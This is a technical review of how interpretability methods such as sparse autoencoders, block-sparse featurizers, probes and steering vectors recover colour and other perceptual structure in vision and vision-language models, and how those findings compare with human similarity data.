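Probes for hue, such as the circle that UKP Lab fitted to Qwen2.5-VL's activity, need every stimulus to be labelled with its hue. Other methods use only a network's activity, which they split into features that researchers interpret afterwards. If one of these methods found a ring of hues, the ring could not have come from the labels. But the most widely used one tends to break rings into pieces, so if it finds no ring, the network may still have one.

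### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe the standard design:

1. An encoder turns the network's activity x into a list of feature activations, f = σ(W_e x + b_e). The function σ is often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.
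2. A sparsity rule keeps most of the activations at zero. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, while "TopK" SAEs keep only the k largest.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction in the dictionary W_d. The SAE multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, x̂ = W_d f + b_d.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, which TopK SAEs don't need.

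Researchers then examine the images that activate each feature most strongly. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues hand-labelled about 6,600 features from a classification transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Early layers had more features for simple properties such as colour, and later layers had more for objects and their parts. Such labels identify features that respond to a colour, but they don't show whether the features for different hues form a ring.

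### Why a ring breaks into arcs

A ring of hues lies in a plane, so two directions can describe it. Hue θ lies at cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times the other. But this description needs negative activations, which a ReLU rules out, and it uses both directions for nearly every hue, which the sparsity rule discourages.

The alternative is to space n directions evenly around the ring and use only the nearest one for each hue. Each direction then responds to an arc of 360/n degrees. If the ring has a radius of 1 and a hue lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the squared error is sin²φ, so adding directions reduces the error. If the SAE instead reconstructs each hue exactly from the two nearest directions, adding directions also reduces the sparsity penalty, because the two activations have a smaller sum.

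| Directions | Arc for each | Average squared error, one active | Average sum of activations, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% | 1.01 |

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from such a ring. With 4, 8 and 24 features, the SAEs divided the ring into progressively shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Dividing common properties this finely could leave fewer features for rarer ones. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct properties because one common shape took up most of the remaining features.

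But tiling depends on the data. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss soon levelled off. Colours vary in this way too, because they differ in chroma, so an SAE trained on colours of every chroma might break up the hue circle less than the results on the simple ring suggest.

### Tests on known shapes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features is active for the whole shape and spans the dimensions the shape occupies. In shattering, different features respond to separate regions, such as the arcs of the ring. In dilution, which lies between the two, many features overlap and several are active in each region.

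They prove that compact capture is possible if k features span the shape's k dimensions, the SAE reconstructs the shape accurately, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a ring, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so directions must be at least 71° apart. Directions spaced 15° apart have a cosine of 0.97, far above the limit, so the proof does not cover a finely tiled ring. The proof also assumes an idealised search for the best features, which a trained encoder only approximates.

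For the synthetic test, the team made 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed each at a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such sums and measured how well a few features could reconstruct each shape's contribution.

The score peaked at about four active features. This is surprising, because four of these shapes occupy ten to eleven dimensions on average, more than four directions can span. The groups of features belonging to each shape were clearest with roughly 8 to 16 active features, which fits the geometry better. In both cases, whether an SAE recovers a shape compactly depends on how many active features the researcher chooses.

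Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on the activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Reconstructing a shape well took many more features than the shape had dimensions. In one case, the model's activity on prompts containing about 900 colour hex codes formed a bowl-like surface with hue running around it, and individual features responded to parts of the hue range. The study did not use human similarity data, so it shows how SAEs divide a colour surface but not whether the surface is human-like.

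### Putting the pieces back together

To rebuild a shape from its pieces, researchers must work out which features belong together. Comparing the features' directions is unreliable, because features on opposite sides of a tiled ring point in opposite directions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its own research, gives the example of temperature in Llama. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, although both belong to the same scale.

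Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether two features tend to be active together after accounting for all the others. The couplings should be mostly positive in compact capture, negative in shattering, where one arc's activity excludes the others, and mixed in dilution. An algorithm then groups features with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers examine the shape of the activity in the space each group spans.

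On the synthetic data, the groups matched the known shapes. In Llama, colour, temperature and political bias appeared as separate groups. The team also compared ways of measuring which features belong together, using three features each for colour, temperature and days of the week. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three sets, but the similarity of directions did not. This test covered only nine features, which the team had picked using labels. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to parts of several shapes blur the groups.

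### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, avoid the need for regrouping by changing the sparsity rule. Their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions. The encoder computes b numbers for each block, and the rule depends only on their combined size:

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²)

In two of the three versions, the BSF keeps the k largest blocks and sets the rest to zero. The third shrinks every block and removes those below a threshold. All three allow negative numbers, and none penalizes using every direction in an active block more than using one.

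Suppose a block with two directions contains the hue ring. Hue θ produces the numbers cos θ and sin θ, whose combined size is always 1. The rule therefore has no basis for favouring one hue over another, so the block can stay active all the way round the ring. The combined size indicates that the property is present, and the two numbers give the hue.

On synthetic sums of 128 known shapes, half of them straight and half curved, a single block explained 93 to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, depending on the version. The ceiling was 99%, and an ordinary SAE reached about 53%.

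This test favours blocks, because Fel and colleagues built the data on their method's assumption that activity is a sum of a few shapes, each in a low-dimensional space. The score also allowed the SAE only as many features per shape as the shape has dimensions, which penalises an SAE that tiles a shape with more features than that. The SAE's low score therefore doesn't mean that it lost the shapes. Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs mostly fragment this geometry rather than lose it.

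No one knows the true shapes in a real vision model, so the team compared how many bits each method needs to reach a given accuracy when describing the activity of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Blocks of two to four directions generally needed fewer bits than single directions. Even blocks with 16 directions available used only two to four on average. A block of this size could hold both hue and chroma, but the averages don't show that any block does.

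Their closest experiment to a colour test on DINOv3 varied the lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and searched for blocks whose activity changed with the light. The size of one block's activity followed the amount of light reaching the object at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded to all twelve models, so neither depended on a particular object.

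The BSF learned these blocks without labels, but Fel and colleagues used the known lighting to find them among thousands of others. Testing the chosen blocks on new objects would rule out a chance match. A pixel baseline would also help, since average pixel brightness rises with the amount of light. They write that an SAE would split the lighting into many directions, but they did not run one on these images.

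### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best visual test of whether these methods recover a circle uses curve orientation instead of hue. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1, an image-classification network, that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Together, the neurons spanned 360 degrees with some gaps. In 2024, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the same network and found features that filled most of the gaps. Kim and colleagues later found similar SAE features in the second layer of a vision transformer.

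In all these cases, each neuron or feature covers only part of the circle. Fel and colleagues trained a BSF on InceptionV1 and showed it drawings of curves at every orientation. A single block with 16 directions stayed active for all of them, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned. Training used no angle labels, so they can't have produced this loop.

The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues broke it down into harmonics, simpler loops that each lie in their own plane. The first goes round once as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The second goes round twice, so curves 180 degrees apart share a position on it, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. The table lists each harmonic's share of the variance.

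| Activity | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's original response | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| The block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Control with only the first harmonic and noise | 66% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

For the control, the team kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with equally strong noise, and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost disappeared, so those in the original response come from the network, not the method.

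Fel and colleagues argue that SAEs, not the network, produce the separate arcs. They also suggest that some neurons respond equally to curves 180 degrees apart because they read the second harmonic. But InceptionV1's own neurons also respond to arcs, and narrowly tuned neurons would produce higher harmonics anyway, because a single broad wave can't describe a narrow response. The arcs and the harmonics may therefore be two descriptions of the same activity. The block's advantage is that it keeps the whole loop in one place.

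The harmonics also affect the relative distances between curves. On a plain circle, curves 180 degrees apart are 1.41 times as far from each other as curves 90 degrees apart. With the block's harmonics, the ratio falls to about 1.15 if each harmonic traces an even circle. Two networks could therefore both have a closed loop of orientations but differ in which curves they represent as similar. The stimulus angle can't show which network is more human-like, because it is a physical property of the drawings, not a measure of how similar they look to people. The same is true of the synthetic shapes and the lighting.

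### From known angles to human hues

The closest comparison with human hue data analyses the colours in photographs instead of a network's activity. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) simulates the cone responses to 503 images of natural scenes, then applies sparse coding, the older method on which SAEs are based. Sparse coding uses a similar loss to an SAE, but searches for the best activations for each colour instead of computing them with a trained encoder. Like a ReLU, the paper's version allows no negative activations.

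With six directions, the method found one each for black, white, red, green, blue and yellow. The last four roughly match the "unique hues", which people describe as containing no trace of any other hue. The red and blue directions responded to wider ranges of hue than the green and yellow ones, as in an experiment in which people rated how much of each of these hues they saw in a colour. Directions for opposite colours, such as red and green, were almost never active together.

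The result depends on the number of directions, which the researchers chose. With five, blue and green had no separate directions, and with seven, black split into a brown and a dark blue or purple. Belsten and colleagues claim only a broad correspondence with the unique hues, because these hues differ between people and their angles depend on how the axes are scaled.

This result suggests that researchers testing vision models should also train an SAE on the pixel colours alone, as another baseline. An SAE trained on an encoder could produce human-like hue features just because of the colours in the photographs. The result also suggests that the pieces of a broken ring can be informative. The sparsity rule may cause the break, but the colours in the data can influence where the pieces lie.

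None of these studies compares a vision model's features with human hue data. An experiment to do this could use the 93 colours for which Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity ratings:

1. Train an SAE and a BSF on an encoder's activity for ordinary photographs, without colour labels.
2. Recolour objects in new photographs at random, and select the block or group of SAE features that responds most to colour and least to the object. This step should not use the order of the hues.
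3. Show the 93 colours on other objects and calculate the distances between them within the selected block or group.
4. Compare these distances with the human ratings, using both RSA and unsupervised alignment. Do the same for the whole embedding, the pixel values, randomly chosen blocks, and an SAE and a BSF trained on pixel colours.

If the selected block matched human ratings much better than both the whole embedding and the pixel baselines did, the encoder would contain human-like colour structure that ordinary RSA had missed. If the block contained a clear ring but its distances did not match the ratings, the encoder would represent hue but organise it differently from people. Recoloured photographs are safer test images than flat patches, because a BSF trained on photographs might not activate its colour block for images unlike its training data.

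## Tests that change a model's internal colour signal

A probe can find a colour in a model's activity even if the model does not use it. For example, a vision-language model shown a blue banana may still answer that the banana is yellow. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on 493 images of recoloured objects. The models favoured the visible colour over the usual one in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes detected the visible colour about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

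To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and check whether the output changes too. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on the blue banana and replaced its activity at one layer with the activity from a run on an ordinary yellow banana. Replacing all the tokens (the vectors that stand for patches of the image or pieces of text) switched 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token switched 0 to 1%. The image tokens alone produced most of the effect, so the answers depend on them. But patching swaps everything about the image, so it can't isolate the colour signal.

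Steering is more specific. It needs a concept vector for each colour, which is a direction in the model's activity taken to stand for that colour. If v_A is the vector for the original colour, v_B the vector for the new one, and both have length 1, each token h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

If a token has 3 units of activity along the vector for red, a colour swap removes them and adds 3 units along the vector for blue. If the model then calls a red rose blue, it must be using activity along these vectors. The swap removes the red signal completely only if the vectors are at right angles. If the cosine between them is 0.4, 40% of the red signal remains, because the blue vector points partly towards red.

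Changing an object's colour in a model's output can require both suppressing the features for the old colour and amplifying those for the new one. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes an experiment on an image generator with the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table". Amplifying the generator's blue features had no visible effect, and suppressing its red features mostly produced a green apple. Doing both produced a blue apple in three of five attempts.

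### Six colours in three models

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) applied the formula above to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They changed the image tokens just before the language model received them, and compared ways of finding vectors for red, green, blue, yellow, orange and purple.

For the class averages, they used drawings of a single coloured shape. They averaged the relevant tokens for each colour and subtracted the average over all colours. For the probes, they used scenes with many shapes and trained each probe to detect whether one colour was present. An image has 256 tokens, so the probe has to combine them. It gives token t the weight

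α_t = exp(h_t · u) / Σ exp(h_s · u)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and u is a direction that the probe learns. The probe then takes the weighted average of the tokens and scores it along the same u. A single vector therefore both selects the tokens and detects the colour.

Savietto and colleagues also tried regularising the probes. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which a set of probe vectors varied, and discarded the rest of each vector. For example, they kept ten directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape.

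The steering test used 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colours. The team steered each photograph towards each of the other five colours, making 300 attempts. They counted only photographs whose colour the model had named correctly before steering, and accepted only the exact name of the new colour, so they rejected "lime" for green.

| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy at detecting colours in test images | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
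| Steering success, probe vectors | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Steering success, regularised probe vectors | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Steering success, class averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

In Qwen and Gemma, probes that detected colours almost perfectly were nearly useless for steering. Steering with class averages worked in all three models, even though the averages came from drawings with a single RGB value per colour and the photographs contained varied shades and lighting. This is good evidence that the language models use these averages as directions when they name colours, but it doesn't show whether the vision encoders use them in their own earlier layers.

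Regularisation helped in every model, and in InternVL the regularised probes beat the class averages. That lead is uncertain because it is about 11 attempts out of 300, and the attempts share the same 60 photographs.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. The first is redness plus brightness, and the second is brightness alone. The best probe for redness subtracts the second number from the first. Steering along this probe's vector raises the first number and lowers the second, so it makes the image darker as well as redder. The class averages for red and other colours differ only in the first number, so steering along the difference between them changes redness alone.

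*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this problem with simulated activity. A classifier's weights deviated from the concept's true direction to cancel an unrelated signal, while a vector based on the pattern of activity recovered the true direction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the range between these two kinds of vector in three language models:

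w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how activity varies within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a vector that corrects strongly for this variation, like a good probe, and a very large λ gives the difference between averages. Sadeghi and Becker compared the vectors at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering vector was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

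For sentiment, a vector in between steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, although this gain shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. InternVL's regularised probes might be a similar compromise.

Differences in training data or in the size of the change could also explain Savietto and colleagues' result. They trained their probes on crowded scenes with one label per scene, but computed their class averages from single shapes. Of all vectors of length 1, the class average gives the largest measured gap between red tokens and the average token. The formula makes a change only as large as the signal it measures, so it makes a smaller change with the probe vectors. A larger change along those vectors might have worked better.

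The results for photographs also do not apply to plain linear probes, because Savietto and colleagues tested only attention-based probes on photographs. They tested a plain linear probe, which averages all 256 tokens before computing a weighted sum, only on combinations of colour and shape in synthetic scenes. They set a strict standard for success in that test. For example, when they steered a red square towards a blue triangle, the model had to report the triangle, stop reporting the square and still report a third object.

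| Steering success, colour–shape pairs | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Regularised attention-based probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Plain linear probe | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Class average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The plain probes detected the pairs less accurately than the attention-based ones (73 to 89%, against 98 to 99.9%), but in Qwen they steered far better. The attention-based probes' failure in that model therefore does not extend to all linear probes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also gives examples in which adding or subtracting a linear probe's weights changed a model's answer as expected. How well plain probes for single colours would steer a model shown photographs remains untested.

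### Weaker colour steering in CLIP

Class averages don't always work either. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images, each showing one of ten colour words in one of ten ink colours. When the word didn't match the ink colour, CLIP chose the right description of the word 97.8% of the time, but of the ink colour only 20% of the time.

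They then edited CLIP's image embeddings by subtracting the average for one word or ink and adding the average for another. An edit succeeded if the embedding ended up closer to the description of the new property than to that of the old one. Edits to the word succeeded for all pairs, but edits to the ink succeeded for only 33 of 90 (36.67%). The ink vectors were less than half as long as the word vectors, and the average cosine between pairs of ink vectors was about 0.79.

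These results don't contradict those of Savietto and colleagues, whose photographs were not designed to contain competing colour words. One team also edited CLIP's single final embedding, while the other edited all the image tokens that a language model receives. A colour signal could be strong in the tokens but weak in the final embedding. The high cosine similarity may also be partly due to features that all the images share, such as their white background.

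### Choosing between the visible and the usual colour

Other experiments change whether a model relies on the image or on its prior knowledge, rather than which colour it detects. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three vision-language models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour most strawberries are. They used the average difference in activity between the two questions as a steering vector, which switched an average of 92.5% of the targeted answers from the usual colour to the visible one. Steering in the opposite direction worked in only 46 to 57% of cases.

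Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found a similar asymmetry in five models. They switched off 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This flipped 68 to 96% of the answers about an object's usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. They conclude that the models answer with the visible colour by default, unless a few heads override it with the remembered colour.

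Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering three models towards the visible colour, but this raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, from starting levels of 84 to 88%. One of their methods used the average difference between recoloured and ordinary images. This average covered many different colour changes, so the parts specific to each colour would largely cancel out.

All these studies show that visible colour affects models' answers. None of them changes a model's internal colour signal from one particular hue to another, so they don't test whether a model arranges colours as people do.

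### A ring of 100 hues

Savietto and colleagues calculated class-average vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel. The vectors formed a closed ring with the greens bunched together. The cosine between two hues' vectors fell as the gap between the hues grew to about 90 degrees, then rose again in places.

The three models had nearly identical geometry, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their similarity tables. This agreement doesn't show that they are human-like, because all three received the same coloured squares and part of the pattern may come from that input.

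The researchers then tested whether the geometry predicts behaviour. Each model saw 4 to 12 labelled squares and had to choose the one most similar to a separate target colour. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the score of its chosen answer minus the average score of the others. They used two predictors, the similarities between concept vectors and a similarity that decreases linearly with distance in HSV hue.

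| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, HSV hue | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Choices predicted correctly, concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Choices predicted correctly, HSV hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

Concept vectors predicted confidence much better than HSV hue did, but predicted the choice itself about equally well. Their advantage could come from how the two measures treat very different colours, rather than from the bunched greens. The HSV measure keeps falling until the opposite side of the colour wheel, while the similarity between concept vectors stops falling after about 90 degrees. This alone could improve the correlation, since a model may treat all very different colours as equally poor matches.

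A simple control would replace each hue pair's similarity with the average for all pairs the same distance apart on the wheel. This would keep the levelling-off but remove the bunching. If the averaged similarities predicted confidence as well as the originals, the bunching would not matter for this task.

### Bunched greens and the HSV yardstick

Savietto and colleagues interpret the bunching as the influence of language, because people call all these hues "green". In their results section, they write that the language model's separate word tokens warp the ring. In their conclusion, however, they leave open whether the tokens or something else causes the pattern, and they don't claim to have demonstrated categorical perception. The vectors also come from image tokens that the language model has not yet processed, so language could have shaped them only during training.

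There is a simpler possible explanation. The team measured the bunching against HSV, whose equal steps don't look equally large. *Exploiting Colorimetry for Fidelity in Data Visualization* (2020) reports that the perceived change per degree of HSV hue varies by an order of magnitude around the wheel. The greens fall in one of its slowest stretches, as CIEDE2000 shows for fully saturated colours (with D65 as the reference white):

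| Stretch of the HSV wheel | Length in degrees | CIEDE2000 difference |
|---|---|---|
| From 110° to pure green at 120° | 10 | 0.6 |
| From 100° to 140°, summed over ten-degree steps | 40 | about 6 |
| From cyan at 180° to 190° | 10 | 16 |

The 40-degree stretch of greens therefore covers less than half the perceptual distance of ten degrees on the blue side of cyan. *Good Colour Maps* (Kovesi, 2015) describes similar "flat spots" in the colour scales used for scientific data. These flat spots can hide features as large as a tenth of the data range.

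A model that spaced hues exactly as people see them would therefore also bunch the greens when given hues evenly spaced in HSV. At least some of the bunching may reflect human-like colour structure that does not come from language. Copying the pixel values would not produce it, because every ten degrees on this wheel changes one colour channel by the same amount.

Repeating the analysis with CIEDE2000 would help to separate perception from naming:

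1. Calculate the CIEDE2000 difference between each of the 100 hues and its neighbour, and compare it with the distance between their concept vectors. This needs no new images. If the two are proportional, the greens are no more tightly bunched than perception predicts.
2. Choose new hues in equal CIEDE2000 steps, all with the same lightness and chroma, so that only hue can affect the distances.
3. Compare steps within green with steps across its borders with yellow and blue. If naming warps the ring, steps across a border should be longer even though the CIEDE2000 differences are equal.
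4. Run the same test on encoders trained without captions. If they have the same long steps at the borders, captions are unlikely to be the cause.

CIEDE2000 should also replace HSV hue as the rival predictor of confidence. The formula is less reliable for large colour differences, so human similarity ratings would be better for colours far apart on the ring.

### Steering around the ring

The steering experiment tested six separate vectors but not the ring of hues between them. Swapping red for green could work even if the model did not use the order red, orange, yellow, green.

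*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering a model that predicts the movement of a simulated car from images. The model's activity for the car's different positions lay on a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line between the same two endpoints made it jump. The same comparison could be used to test hue. A straight line between opposite colours would cut through the middle of the ring of hues, while a path around the ring should pass through the hues in between.

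In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) steered the image generator FLUX to colours throughout such a space. They passed 400 plain colour images through the part of FLUX that compresses images, and found that three dimensions explained essentially all the variation. Hue formed a circle, with saturation as the distance from its centre and lightness as a separate axis. When the prompt didn't name a colour, moving FLUX's activity to a chosen place in this space raised the share of objects with the requested colour from 9% to 72%. Naming the colour in the prompt instead gave 79%. For plain images in 51 colours, steering missed the target by an average of 11 CIEDE2000 units, compared with 20 for prompts.

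This shows that the generator uses the whole colour space, but not that the space is human-like. The compression is trained to reproduce pixels, and Pach and colleagues used hue, saturation and lightness coordinates that come directly from pixel values.

The same approach would work with a vision-language model. Researchers could steer the model's colour signal for an object to each of the 100 hues in turn and ask the model to pick the matching colour from a chart. If its choices moved around the chart in order, the model would be using the ring as well as the six named colours. The CIEDE2000 difference between each choice and the intended hue would show how precisely it uses the ring.

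## Visual similarity beyond colour

Colour is a good test case because its three dimensions are well established. For materials and everyday objects, researchers do not know in advance how many dimensions human similarity judgements have. They have applied much the same methods to these, and also to the detection of faint patterns, where the human data are about as solid as for colour.

### Contrast sensitivity

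People's ability to see faint stripes depends on how fine the stripes are. Researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light–dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect, so someone who can detect stripes down to 0.5% contrast has a sensitivity of 200.

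Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, compared human contrast vision with the embeddings of 45 image encoders. They explain that human sensitivity to contrast peaks for stripes between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. The optics of the eye blur finer stripes. Inhibition between neighbouring nerve cells weakens the response to broader ones, which makes vision less affected by gradual changes in lighting.

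The team gave each encoder a plain grey image and the same image with a patch of stripes, and measured the angle between the two embeddings. They tested many stripe widths, varying the contrast from half to twice the human threshold for each width. An encoder scored close to 1 if the angle rose with contrast and if, at any given multiple of the threshold, it was the same for every width. The score therefore measures the shape of the sensitivity curve, not its height.

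No encoder followed the human curve for sensitivity across spatial frequencies. DINOv2 was most sensitive at middle frequencies, as people are, but OpenCLIP's responses were erratic. DINOv2's peak is weak evidence of human-like sensitivity, because the team had to assume how many pixels fill one degree of visual angle. They used 60, which makes one cycle per 14-pixel DINOv2 patch equal to 4.3 cycles per degree, so patch size may contribute to the peak.

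The encoders did better on masking, where people need more contrast to detect a pattern on a patterned background than on a plain one. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched how steeply human thresholds rise with background contrast. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain plenty of masking but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. Pixel values alone would not produce this match, since a stronger background hardly changes the angle between two pixel vectors. But networks normally rescale their activity at each layer, which could cause some masking even before training. Testing untrained copies would therefore be a useful control.

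DINOv2 and OpenCLIP also showed some contrast constancy. To people, clearly visible stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong whatever their width, so objects keep their appearance as they move away. The two encoders had this property except for very broad stripes.

Cai and colleagues also tested ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure designed to model early human vision. It beat the encoders on nearly all the detection tests, so the tests can reveal human-like sensitivity. But it was tested using its own score rather than the angle between embeddings, so its success doesn't show that the angle is a good readout. The team chose the angle because it agreed best with human data among the measures they tried. Because this choice favours the encoders, it strengthens the evidence that they fail at detection but weakens the evidence that they succeed at masking.

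### Materials in pictures and words

Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, used an image generator to make 72 pictures of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen, placing similar materials close together. They also described each picture's material, colour, optical properties, softness or hardness, and surface texture. The team converted the descriptions into embeddings with CLIP's text encoder and compared the distances between these embeddings with the distances from the arrangement task.

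The correlation between the group averages was 0.74. But unsupervised alignment, which matches items using only the distances within each set, paired 9 of the 72 pictures correctly (12.5%), compared with about one by chance. Most errors were between pictures that looked alike, such as two soaps, so the descriptions captured the broad kind of material but not the finer differences. Leaving out the materials' names lowered the correlation to 0.50, so much of the broad agreement came from those names.

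Liao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared OpenCLIP's image embeddings with the visual arrangements. The correlation was 0.68, but only 11 of the 72 pictures matched.

These matching rates are hard to judge without knowing how many pictures would match between two groups of people. On average, one person's arrangement correlated at only 0.41 with the mean of the others. OpenCLIP's average correlation with individuals was 0.35, so it predicted a person's arrangement nearly as well as the mean of other people's arrangements did. Some of the item-level mismatch may therefore come from variation between people rather than from the model.

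### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

The odd-one-out task is the main source of human similarity data for everyday objects. A person sees three photographs and chooses the object least like the other two, which implies that those two are the most similar pair. Unlike a rating, this choice doesn't depend on how each person uses a numerical scale.

The THINGS collection has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, gathered 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people and used a model to fill in the rest. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most close to zero. The similarity S between two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers. The probability that people judge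 a and b the most similar pair among a, b and c is

p = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

Training adjusts the numbers to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each position in the list is a dimension, which researchers name by looking at the objects with the highest values in that position. An earlier set of 1.46 million choices produced 49 dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". The larger set produced 66, partly because some earlier dimensions split, for example into "plant-related" and "green".

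The model predicts about 64% of new choices, compared with 33% for guessing. No model could predict every choice, because people often disagree. Suppose 15 of 25 people choose the candelabra from a knife, a table and a candelabra. A model that gives one answer per triplet can agree with at most 15 of them, or 60%. The noise ceiling is the average of this limit over many triplets. For THINGS it is about 68%, so the fitted model achieves roughly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing.

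The ceiling depends on whether it includes differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues repeated triplets with the same person, the answers agreed 86% of the time. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, since the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later. But the gap between this figure and the 68% agreement between people suggests that people differ consistently in what they find similar, and a single model of the average person can't capture those differences.

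### Fitting a model to human choices

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, applied the odd-one-out task to networks. They paired the two images with the highest cosine similarity and checked whether people had chosen the remaining image as the odd one out. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (correlation 0.10). Size and architecture also made little difference, while the training data and objective mattered much more.

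The team then learned a matrix W that transforms every embedding x, so that the similarity between two images becomes

S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

They chose W to make the human choices as likely as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on images of other objects. The networks trained on captioned images or on a very large labelled collection predicted 60 to 61.5% of the human choices, about four-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. The same transforms improved the match with two other datasets, in which people had arranged images by similarity.

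A transform W can change which of three images is the odd one out. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, one for whether it shows an animal and one for the brightness of the background. A cat is at (1, 0), a dog at (1, 3) and a lamp at (0, 0). The straight-line distance from the cat is 1 to the lamp and 3 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If W divides the second number by ten, the cat is only 0.3 from the dog, and the odd one out becomes the lamp, the choice most people would make.

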